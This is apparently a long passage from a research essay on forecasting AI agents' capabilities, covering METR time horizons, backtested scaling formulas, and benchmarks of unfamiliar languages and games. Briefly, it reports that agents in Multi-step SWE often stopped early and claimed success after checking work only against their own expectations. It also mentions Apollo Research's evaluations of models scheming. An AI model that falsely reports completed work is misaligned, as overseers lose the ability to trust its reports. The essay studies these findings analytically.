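Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were about 24 percentage points below the automatic ones. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed the tests. Some of it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem.

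Suppose a loss of that size holds at every task length, so that maintainers always reject half of the code that passes the tests. An agent that passes the tests 80% of the time would then produce acceptable code only 40% of the time, so its 50% horizon by the maintainers' standard would be shorter than its 80% horizon by the tests. On METR's curve, that is less than a fifth of its 50% horizon by the tests.

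METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their code after a review, and better prompts might have prevented many of the complaints about style. Code quality was also improving, and accounted for most of the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But an agent that links two systems without an engineer would get no feedback from a maintainer, so the one-attempt result may be more relevant here.

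The study is much less informative about growth. The maintainers' scores rose more slowly than the automatic scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year, which would support Naam. But when METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily be zero. In one of the three projects, the maintainers' scores rose faster.

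Automatic scoring has another drawback, which no reviewer can correct afterwards. If a program can grade a task, an AI company can train on similar tasks. Kwa points out that a benchmark could avoid overestimating real performance only if its tasks were more realistic than the companies' training tasks, and that tasks that realistic are hard to build.

### Context that nobody wrote down

Unlike METR's self-contained tasks, most real work depends on earlier conversations, familiarity with the code, and knowledge nobody has put into words. METR already allows for this by measuring its tasks in a newcomer's time, so a 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a newcomer 27 hours, not an experienced employee.

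This reply could explain most of the gap in level. On METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Dividing 27 hours by those factors gives 1.5 to 5.4 hours of an insider's time, a range that includes the 2.2 hours fitted to OpenAI's data. At 80% success, the same division gives 18 to 65 minutes, and the fitted 16 minutes is just below that range.

The agreement is weak evidence at best. The contractors worked on one organisation's code, and OpenAI's September report gives only the time "a human" would take, who need not be an experienced insider. Missing context is also unlikely to explain the whole gap, because METR measured a substantial effect from maintainers' rejections. The two causes probably overlap, since knowing a project's conventions is a kind of context.

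Even if the reply is right, it doesn't make the agent more useful. If the travel agency changes the age at which a child counts as an adult, an engineer who has looked after the hotel's link for years might know whom to ask and fix the adapter in ten minutes, while a newcomer might need half a day. An agent that does the job saves the hotel ten minutes of the engineer's time, even though it has done half a day of a newcomer's work. The newcomer's time is a fairer measure when the two systems have never been connected, because nobody yet knows the whole link, although each company has people who know its own side.

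Kwa's note lists other common misreadings. A horizon is not the length of time an agent can work alone, since agents usually finish much faster than people. A 50% horizon of a given length also doesn't mean that people can delegate every shorter task. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, especially when reliability is critical and mistakes are hard to spot, as with a hotel's price feed. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation either, because although the agent may need help half as often, its failures will probably be more complex and take people longer to fix.

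Kwa also reports that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. That result predates the computer-use gains of 2026, but it is still a problem for Marro and Torr's argument, because an agent that uses a website when a service has no API relies on a skill with a much shorter measured horizon than coding.

### Level and growth

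Naam and METR disagree about the level less than the ratios suggest, and Naam credits METR with understanding the gap and working to improve its tests. Their disagreement about growth is more serious, because forecasts from the trend can still hold if the gap is large, but not if it is widening.

Kwa puts much more weight on the slope of the long-run trend, in which the horizon doubles every six or seven months, than on any single model's horizon. The apparent speed-up in 2025 is less certain. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a consistent error in METR's estimated lengths for long tasks could have distorted it.

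The companies' internal figures are also rising quickly, though they don't all measure the same thing. According to Anthropic's index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and The Rundown AI notes that some of the ratings came from Claude itself. Naam's comparison uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, so Anthropic's agents could be well ahead of the ones compared. But Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and says that humans remain involved even as some parts become automated.

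OpenAI's researchers rely on agents despite their short horizons. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Researchers also complained about agents' poor research judgement and "AI slop". An unreliable agent can be worth having when a skilled person checks its work and sends it back, but the forecast about integrations is for agents working without that person.

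The dates then depend heavily on the success rate chosen. If the fitted 50% horizon kept doubling every five months from 2.2 hours, it would reach 167 hours, a month of work, in about mid-2029, compared with September 2027 on METR's recent trend. If the fitted 80% horizon kept growing by 30% every seven months, it would reach 167 hours in about 2041, compared with May 2028 on METR's trend.

Two months of data can't support a forecast for 2041, and the flattening curve may account for much of the delay. But a link between a hotel and a travel agency has to work far more than 80% of the time. A company's record on thousands of 15-minute tasks would be more informative about that kind of reliability than another rise in the 50% horizon.

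## The case for forecasting only from measures that have been tested

Naam and METR disagree about which curve to extend. Other researchers first ask whether a method of extending curves has ever predicted results that its developers had not seen. The standard check is a backtest, in which a forecaster hides the scores of the newest models, fits a formula to the scores of older ones, and measures how far the formula misses the hidden scores. On this view, a forecast deserves about as much trust as its method's record on such tests supports. Committing to a formula also leaves forecasters less room to revise a fairly good guess into a worse one, as Cotra did.

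### From many benchmark scores to one number

Much of this work builds on *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). The models it studied are long out of date, but later forecasters still use its method. Earlier scaling laws predicted performance from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Those laws work within one family of models, such as the three sizes of Llama 2, but they transfer badly between families because some developers get better performance from the same compute. Ruan and colleagues avoided this problem by predicting performance from models' existing benchmark scores.

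"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, covering areas including general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. It then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second combination that accounts for the most of what is left, and so on. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, which means that a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the rest. The first three components together explained about 97%.

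An S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, then links the components to a target task. In most of the experiments the formula comes down to:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(\beta_1 P_1 + \beta_2 P_2 + \beta_3 P_3 + \alpha), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$P_1$, $P_2$ and $P_3$ are a model's values on the three components, and the researchers estimate the weights $\beta$ and the constant $\alpha$ from data. The curve is nearly flat at the bottom and steep in the middle, so an ability can seem to appear suddenly even though the components have grown steadily.

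To test this, Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to the 47 weaker models and used it to predict the performance of the 30 stronger ones. They included four tasks that other researchers had called "emergent", meaning that the performance of large models could not be predicted from that of small ones. On these tasks, the squared error was 3 to 12 times smaller than when they predicted from training compute. They also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, and the predictions remained accurate. This is a stricter test than a backtest because they could not have adjusted the formulas to fit the newer results.

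They also predicted agents' performance from tests that involve no agent. When they withheld the top tenth of models, their predictions for those models were within about 1.5 percentage points on one agent benchmark and 6 on another, and relied heavily on programming scores. This is encouraging for forecasting agents from simpler measures, but the withheld models were only GPT-4 and Claude 2, running in simple harnesses.

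### Six formulas and 38 models

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues used the same idea to make forecasts with dates. They compared six formulas for predicting the frontier, meaning the best score that any model had reached by a given date. Each formula starts from either a model's release date or its training compute. It then predicts the benchmark score directly, or first predicts a general measure of ability, which is either the first principal component or an Elo rating, the kind used in chess. The Elo ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two models' answers and pick the better one.

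For the backtest, Pimpale and colleagues divided 38 models with scores on six benchmarks into four groups of about equal size by release date. They fitted each formula to the oldest group, then the oldest two, then the oldest three, each time predicting the next group. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) for frontier models on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.10 means about ten percentage points.

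| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through first principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The route from release date through the principal component did best. Pimpale and colleagues nevertheless chose the runner-up, from release date through Elo, because nearly every frontier model has a public Elo rating, while many lack the benchmark scores needed to compute the component. The chosen method has two steps:

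$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \sigma(ez + f)$$

Here $x$ is the release date, $z$ is the Elo rating and $y$ is the benchmark score. Substituting one formula into the other gives $y = \sigma(ecx + ed + f)$, the same kind of S-curve in the release date that the direct method uses. The Elo rating probably helps because it lets more models be used in the fit. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the straight line to the few frontier models but could fit the S-curve to every model.

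The backtest's six benchmarks tested written answers, not agents, and some of its test periods lasted only two months. Forecasting agent benchmarks eleven months ahead therefore required assuming that the backtest's results would carry over to agents and to forecasts that far ahead.

### What they forecast and what happened

Pimpale and colleagues forecast performance on three agent benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, and Cybench has 40 challenges from cybersecurity competitions. RE-Bench, from METR, has seven open-ended problems in machine learning research. A RE-Bench score of 0 matches the starting code, and a score of 1 matches the level of human experts.

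They made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, the work of getting the best out of a model. For the low forecasts on the first two benchmarks, they ran 17 models in a simple harness with a command line, Python and a file editor. For the high forecasts, they added the best results from public leaderboards. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their harness and 62% in the best public one. For RE-Bench they had only METR's results for eight models, which METR had obtained with little elicitation.

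The outcomes below are the best scores by the end of 2025 in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Benchmark | Low forecast, January 2026 | High forecast, January 2026 | Best score reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

Only the high forecast for SWE-bench Verified was within the error of about ten points that the backtest suggested. It was about six points too high, and a model reached the forecast score a few months later. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6% in April 2026, according to There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* page. *AI 2027* was also too optimistic about this benchmark. It predicted 85% by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

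The low forecast for SWE-bench Verified missed by much more, in the other direction. The 80.9% score came from Claude Opus 4.5. Wizwand, a site that collects scores, lists the same model at 77.8% in a minimal harness on its page *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*. Pimpale and colleagues had expected a gap of 33 points between minimal and elaborate harnesses, but for Opus 4.5 it was about three.

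Newer models apparently need less help from the software around them. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found something similar on a harder benchmark, where OpenAI's own harness beat a bare terminal by 25 points for GPT-5 but by only about four for GPT-5.4. Smaller versions of GPT-5.4 still gained 12 to 15 points, so elicitation still matters.

The best score on Cybench was 16 points above the high forecast. The RE-Bench result was also well above the forecast, but it comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks. A developer may also have put more effort into elicitation than METR had.

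Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when agents would reach certain levels:

- **90% on SWE-bench Verified.** The high forecast was March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027, and the low forecast was January 2028. By September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97%, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. It did so in mini-SWE-agent, which SWE-bench describes as a simple loop with no special structure, so the low forecast was at least 16 months too late.
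- **90% on Cybench.** The high forecast was December 2026, with an interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Claude Opus 4.6, whose *System Card* (2026) Anthropic published in February 2026, solved all 35 of the challenges that Anthropic ran, as a *Cybench* summary of the company's results shows. Solving just one of the five omitted challenges would have been enough for 90% of the full set, so agents probably got there before the interval began.
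- **Expert level on RE-Bench.** The forecast was December 2026, and the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Agents reached this level about a year early, but an interval of nearly eight years is hard to miss.

The authors had warned that their forecasts might be too low. Nearly all their data came from models that predate the widespread use of reasoning models, which use extra computation while working on an answer. It was therefore not very surprising that the forecasts were too low, but the backtest could not have shown by how much.

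People did about as well without a formula. The forecasting group AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the same three scores for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reports median answers of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, 62% on Cybench and 1.1 on RE-Bench. The first two were slightly less accurate than the high forecasts, but the third was almost exactly right. Some respondents had the advantage of answering after OpenAI announced o3, an early reasoning model. Three benchmarks are too few to rank the two approaches, but they provide no evidence that a backtested formula predicts better than a crowd of interested people.

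The same crowd did much worse at forecasting AI companies' revenue. It expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Its skill at forecasting benchmarks evidently did not extend to forecasting how much customers would pay for AI.

### Predicting new models, new tasks and later hours

Later studies have withheld other kinds of result, which helps show where prediction works and where it breaks down.

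Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate the score that a developer can expect to attain with a given amount of training compute. They call this a capability boundary. Ordinary regression would fit a curve through the middle of the data. They instead use quantile regression to fit a curve that 98% of models should fall below, which tracks the best models without chasing a few freak results. The boundary is again a sigmoid:

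$$q(z) = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a + bz)$$

Here $z$ is the logarithm of the training compute, $y_0$ is the floor and $L$ is the height of the curve above it. The researchers fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked what share of the next period's models fell below it. They did this for three pairs of consecutive periods, using models from mid-2022 to March 2025. The share differed from the intended 98% by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a method that ignored compute.

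On four of the six benchmarks, the boundary stayed within two points of its target. The main exception was hard mathematics, where newer models kept scoring above the boundary. In a separate analysis by size, the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from about 3% to 94% on the mathematics benchmark between the earliest and latest dates in the data, and from 15% to 52% on a benchmark of general knowledge. Some of that rise may come from developers using more compute on models of the same size. But the formula failed most clearly on the skill that new training methods had improved most, and agents depend heavily on skills of that kind.

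Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, make a finer prediction, the chance that a particular agent will solve a particular coding task. They use item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who sit different exams:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta_m + \theta_s - \beta_j)$$

$\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $\theta_s$ is the harness's contribution, and $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of task $j$. METR's time-horizon curve is similar, but uses the logarithm of human working time in place of difficulty. For a task that no agent has tried, Ge and colleagues estimate difficulty from the task's description, existing code, tests and reference solution.

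Accuracy here is the chance that the formula ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The baselines in the table use only average success rates.

| What the formula had not seen | Accuracy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| New pairings of known models and harnesses | 0.92–0.93 | 0.84–0.85 |
| New tasks from a known benchmark | 0.76–0.84 | 0.66–0.73 |
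| An entire benchmark | 0.70–0.74 | 0.57–0.64 |

The bottom row matters most for integrations, since linking a hotel to a travel agency is more like a task from a new benchmark than another task from an old one. Even that row may overstate the method's accuracy, because the formula needs a reference solution, and the hotel doesn't yet have one. It would be the working adapter that the hotel wants to buy. The method also can't handle a model that nobody has tested, so it can predict which tasks today's agents will manage but not what next year's will do.

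The smallest errors come from ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), published in July, which predicts how an agent will do late in a job from how it did early on. The researchers gave five models, all now superseded, at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks in areas such as software, science and office work. They fitted the average score over time to this curve:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

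$S_{\max}$ is the score the agent would eventually approach, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time to get halfway there, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the score rises. For every model, curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted scores over the remaining 5.5 hours with a typical error below one point.

Some of that precision comes from the design. The score is the agent's best so far, so it can never fall, and the researchers averaged it over all 134 tasks. On a single task, an agent's score may stay flat for hours and then jump. A company that runs thousands of jobs could use such a curve to decide how long to let agents work, but a hotel waiting for one adapter would learn little from it. The tasks also provide plenty of feedback, including scores from a hidden judge, whereas a mistaken tax field produces none. *EdgeBench* also reports that agents' learning speed has been doubling about every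 three months, but this is an ordinary trend across recent models, and the 6.5-hour test does not support it.

Short tests of basic skills would be the easiest predictors to run if they worked. Brown, Du Toit and colleagues (2025), in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, designed simple generated tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability, which they suspected long tasks depend on. Scores on one adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. One of the tests takes about ten steps, compared with hundreds for many of the benchmarks its scores correlate with.

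Stronger models tend to do better at everything, as the principal components show, so almost any two tests will correlate across a wide enough range of models. This makes a correlation of 0.95 less impressive than it sounds. The predictions for SWE-bench were correct but had large error bars. The approach has done worse in other areas. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* reports that tests of component skills poorly predicted the results of its fuller tests of whether models scheme, or covertly pursue goals of their own.

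### What a backtest cannot cover

Every backtest depends on the conditions of its period. The arrival of reasoning models made most of the forecasts for 2026 inaccurate, and no one could have predicted it from the older data. Supporters of tested measures can fairly reply that untested forecasts have the same weakness, and that they can at least tell when their own are out of date. If well over 2% of new models land above a capability boundary, the boundary no longer holds and forecasters can refit it. But they can detect the change only after it happens, which is too late for anyone who has already planned around the old curve.

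Saturation is a more practical problem. When scores follow a sigmoid, the gain in ability that raises a score from 50% to 60% raises a score of 97% to only about 98%. On SWE-bench Verified, that one-point gain is five problems out of 500, and chance or a few faulty questions could easily hide it. SWE-bench Verified and Cybench now provide little information about the strongest models.

One remedy is to combine many benchmarks, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* says that the index predicts benchmark scores well. Another remedy is to move to harder tests, but a new test has no track record, and scores on the old test may not predict scores on the new one well. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified but 52.0% on SWE-bench Pro, which has a similar format.

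The bigger gap is that none of the studies above tried to predict whether an integration keeps working or whether two agents reach a deal they can carry out. *Multi-step SWE* (November 2026) suggests why a good predictor for single coding tasks may not be enough. In each of its 69 tasks, an agent takes one codebase through 5 to 15 steps, each built on the agent's own earlier code. The nine frontier models tested often passed individual steps but rarely completed a whole task. When agents failed, they had often stopped early and reported success after checking the work only against their own expectations.

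If an agent passed each step 90% of the time and the steps were independent, it would complete ten in a row only about 35% of the time. In practice, the steps are not independent, since an early mistake can make later ones harder, so even a perfect forecast of the single-step rate would leave the final result uncertain. Software integration is similar because each repair builds on what the agent wrote before.

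Someone who trusted only tested predictors would therefore not use any of these formulas to put a date on the hotel's link. That is defensible, but it doesn't help a hotel decide whether to hire an engineer this year. A forecast based on METR's trend might still be useful if it has a wide range and an explicit assumption that coding skill carries over to integrations.

Researchers could also build the missing test. They would need a fixed set of integrations with behavioural checks, and results from models released over a year or two. Ge and colleagues put an average run of SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500, so running 38 models on a similar test would cost less than $20,000. Most of the expense would come from building realistic systems and changing them over time to see which adapters still work.

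Bargaining would be harder to test in this way because an agent's results depend on whom it faces. Pimpale and colleagues note that an Elo rating has meaning only within the pool of models that produced it. A negotiating agent's record has the same limitation, so good results against the agents of 2026 might be of little help in predicting how it would do against those of 2028.

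## Whether learning from a few examples extends to unfamiliar interfaces

Every forecast so far requires agents to cope with software that did not appear in their models' training data. Whether they can depends partly on whether a model recognises a familiar task in its examples or learns a new one from them, which Brown and colleagues left open. Suppose the hotel's engineer gives an agent three past bookings, each with Booking.com's prices and the Rate that Cloudbeds should store. The model may use the bookings to identify a rule it already knows, such as recording a price with tax included, but if it can learn the rule from the bookings themselves, it could also handle one that only this hotel uses.

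### Recalling a task and learning one

*Beyond Prediction* (2026) traces the recall account to 2021, when researchers described few-shot learning as a form of Bayesian inference. Training covers many tasks, some more common than others, and each example in the prompt shifts probability towards the tasks that fit it. In its simplest form:

$$P(y \mid x, E) = \sum_k P(y \mid x, k)\,P(k \mid E), \qquad P(k \mid E) \propto P(k)\prod_i P(e_i \mid k)$$

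$x$ is the new case, $y$ is the answer, $E$ is the set of examples $e_i$, and $k$ runs over the tasks in training. If "leave tax out" starts nine times as likely as "include tax", and each example is four times as likely under "include tax", then three examples multiply the odds of "include tax" by 64. It ends up about seven times as likely as "leave tax out".

The formula also implies that examples can fail in two ways. First, examples that fit two rules equally well don't change the odds between them. For a Dutch traveller, Booking.com's book price and total are both £167.21, so neither a model nor a human could learn from a thousand Dutch bookings which one the hotel should copy. The second failure occurs only if the model is recalling rules from training. A rule that training never covered has a prior probability of zero, which no number of examples can raise. The model would apply the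 nearest familiar rule instead, probably without any error message.

Early evidence favoured the view that models use examples to recall tasks learned in training. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved that, under mild assumptions, a model trained on text containing a mixture of tasks can identify one of them from a few examples. They concluded that few-shot learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. In some language tasks, examples helped even when their labels were wrong, which suggests that they mainly showed the model what kind of task it had. But *Beyond Prediction* also describes 2023 work in which models learned pairings of inputs and labels that training could not have supplied.

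More recent studies look for task recognition and task learning inside the model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) examined attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text. It found that some heads mainly support recognition and others mainly support learning, then tested the effect of switching off the most important 3% of each kind. When a prompt combined two tasks, each task relied on its own learning heads. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) trained small models on sequences from a fixed set of random processes, and found a "task recognition head" that summarised which process had produced a sequence. With 64 processes, identifying the right one takes six bits of information, and the summary approached that limit over training. This is recall of processes seen in training,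 which would not cover a new one.

So models do both, and the useful question is how far the learning extends. Learning to pair inputs with arbitrary labels is much simpler than working out a business rule.

*In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a September survey, places combining familiar rules between choosing a familiar routine and inferring an unfamiliar rule. A robot that can already sort by colour and follow an order might need an example only to learn that it should now do both. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) make a similar argument about long tasks in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*. Their theory covers new tasks that a plan can split into parts already covered in training.

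Most business rules are probably combinations of this kind. "Add VAT" and "check the traveller's country" are both familiar steps, even if no training text contains the hotel's exact rule. An agent still has to learn which combination the company chose, and it can do so only from examples, documentation, a person or experiments.

### Languages that almost nobody uses

Obscure programming languages make a good test because the problems can stay easy while the language changes. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models 80 short problems in each of five deliberately strange languages. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a strip of memory cells and change them. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. GitHub, where programmers share code, has about 685,000 projects tagged Python, 2,028 tagged Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare, a language whose programs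 read like plays.

The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. In the strange languages, no model scored above 11.2%, even with full documentation in the prompt. Adding three solved programs raised the average by only 0.8 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily explain. Sharma and Chopra contrast this with an earlier result on Pyth, a language derived from Python, where examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. Examples apparently help much more when the new language resembles a familiar one, as we would expect if models rely on recall.

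The kind of failure also varied by language. In Brainfuck and in Befunge-98, whose code is laid out on a grid, GPT-5.4's programs usually ran but often did the wrong thing. In the three rarest languages, 70 to 100% of its programs failed before they could run.

The case for recall became less clear in June, when *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) retested four of the languages with full agents. Each agent could edit files, run its code as often as it liked and keep its work from one problem to the next. It had three submissions per problem and was told only how many hidden tests had passed. The table shows the share of problems that GPT-5.4, now superseded, solved in each study.

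| Language | Documentation only | Three examples added | Up to five rounds of test feedback | Full agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2.5% | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5% | 8.8% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 100% |

The model is the same in every column, so newer training can't explain the jump. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated the code instead of writing it directly. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly and failed, then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500 bytes of output passed. When the researchers banned generators, GPT-5.4 went from solving 79 of the 80 Brainfuck problems to solving 29.

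This looks like the middle possibility, since the agents turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. Knowing the method was not enough for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which solved only 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems when given a written description of it. A small library of working helper code raised that to 64. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 even with the library, and extra test runs barely helped it.

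An agent's score on familiar code is weak evidence of how it will handle an unfamiliar interface. The six agents' scores differed by at most 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified but by as much as 88 points on the strange languages. Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified, just under three points behind Claude Opus 4.6, yet averaged 11% on the strange languages, compared with 87% for Opus.

These unfamiliar languages have complete public specifications, and an interpreter reports exactly what a program did. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) found a similar benefit from exploring and checking in Cangjie, a less common but serious language. Its agent did significantly better there than fine-tuning or looking up documentation. A private booking system may lack the well-structured documentation and informative feedback that the paper says the method depends on.

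### A hundred tasks in a private language

*AgentScript-Eval* (2026), published in November, covers a case closer to the hotel's problem. AgentScript is a language that the business software company Salesforce uses to define customer service agents. A program lists the topics an agent may discuss, the actions it may take and the limits on its behaviour. Public collections of code don't include the language. Salesforce has a stake in the subject, and at least one of the researchers did the work as an intern there.

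The benchmark has 100 tasks from real development work. In 30 of them, a model must write a program from a specification. In another 40, it gets a broken program to fix, usually with three planted faults, and in the other 30 it gets a working program that behaves badly in one respect, which it must correct. The testers compile and run each answer and hold scripted conversations with the resulting agent. They check which actions the agent took, what information it stored and how it replied. A task counts as solved only if the program passes every check.

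AgentScript contains traps much like the Rate field. One setting, `require_user_confirmation`, reads like ordinary English, but if a programmer turns it on for a harmless lookup, such as finding an order, the agent stops to ask the customer for permission. A programmer can also easily swap two of an action's outputs. Programs with either mistake compile but run incorrectly.

Five models attempted the tasks in one go, without examples or tools. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the most (25%), followed by GPT-5.5 (20%). Price was a poor predictor of whether a model's programs compiled. Gemma-4 31B, a small open-weight model, had the highest share that did (48%).

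No model wrote a working program from scratch, but the prompt for those tasks included no documentation or sample of the language, and nobody could write correct code in a language they had never seen. The result mainly confirms that AgentScript was absent from training. The repair tasks are more informative because the supplied program is itself an example. When a working program misbehaved, the prompt described only the symptom, and Opus still fixed 16 of the 30. Some of those symptoms, such as an unwanted request for confirmation, may have pointed fairly directly to a setting's name.

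The next test added two complete example programs. The table shows how many tasks Opus solved in this and the later tests.

| What Claude Opus 4.8 received | Programs that compiled | New programs (of 30) | Broken programs (of 40) | Misbehaving programs (of 30) | Total solved (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 38 | 0 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Two examples | 60 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 21 |
| Compile-and-edit loop | 64 | 5 | 10 | 18 | 33 |
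| Loop and plain documents | 89 | 2 | 13 | 13 | 28 |
| Loop and plugin | 86 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| Loop and rewritten plugin | 98 | 3 | 18 | 16 | 37 |

With two examples, far more of Opus's programs compiled, but the number that worked fell from 25 to 21. *AgentScript-Eval* concludes that examples "teach syntax, not intent". Opus's results fit that conclusion but support it only weakly, because the fall is small enough to be chance and the average share of checks passed hardly changed, from 31.3% to 30.9%. Of the other four models, only Sonnet 5 also improved at compiling, while the other three got slightly or clearly worse. On new programs, where the examples were the only sample of the language, Opus went from none to three.

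For these pass@3 scores, the model wrote one program. The testers ran it three times, because the same program can behave differently each time, and counted the task as solved if any run passed every check. Pass@3 normally means that a model writes three answers and at least one is correct. The rule used here is lenient, since a program that works only half the time would be counted as solving the task 87.5% of the time.

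With the compile-and-edit loop, Opus could compile, run and revise its program for up to 50 turns or 15 minutes. It could also run the testers' grading checks, which a newcomer to a real system would not have. The score rose to 33%, though the two figures are not strictly comparable. According to one passage, the testers graded the agent's final program once, but according to another, they reported the best program it produced along the way.

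Written guidance then made a surprisingly large difference. Salesforce's full plugin, with 40 packs of instructions, cut the score to 14%. The researchers rewrote one pack, the guide to writing new programs, so that the agent would read a short introduction first and look up details as needed. With only that change, the score rose to 37%, the best result in the study. The whole gain came from repairs, even though the guide covered writing new programs. Sonnet 5 also improved, from 16% to 23%, but it did better with a minimal command-line tool (28%).

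By the end, 98 of Opus's programs compiled and only 37 passed every check. Opus could mostly write the unfamiliar syntax correctly, but its programs still often behaved wrongly. All five models are now less capable than the frontier models, which include GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects.

### Games without instructions

On a different test of unfamiliar rules, the newest models do extremely well. The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of reasoning, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 with 135 original games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking a cell (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols, only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Ten members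 of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two completed.

The score rewards efficiency. If a good human player needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the agent needs $a$, the agent scores $(h/a)^2$ for that level, with a cap for agents that use fewer actions than the human. An agent that takes ten times as many actions as the human scores 1%, so trying everything leads to a low score. Later levels count for more than early ones.

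In March, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on ARC-AGI-3, 0.50%. An agent could get that score by completing only the first, easiest level in one of every 13 games, as efficiently as a human. GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model on AgentScript-Eval without tools, later reached 1.5%, then a record, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

Scores then jumped in September, when ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapted one. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

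In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long conversations. It contains no hints about the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, the foundation's co-founder, considers general settings like these fair if every customer can use them, but not harnesses built for the benchmark. The adapted figure is probably more relevant to the hotel, which would have no reason to make its agent discard its earlier reasoning.

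GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. It kept notes on rules, positions and plans in a compact shorthand that it devised during play. This is strong evidence that a model can work out rules it has not been told.

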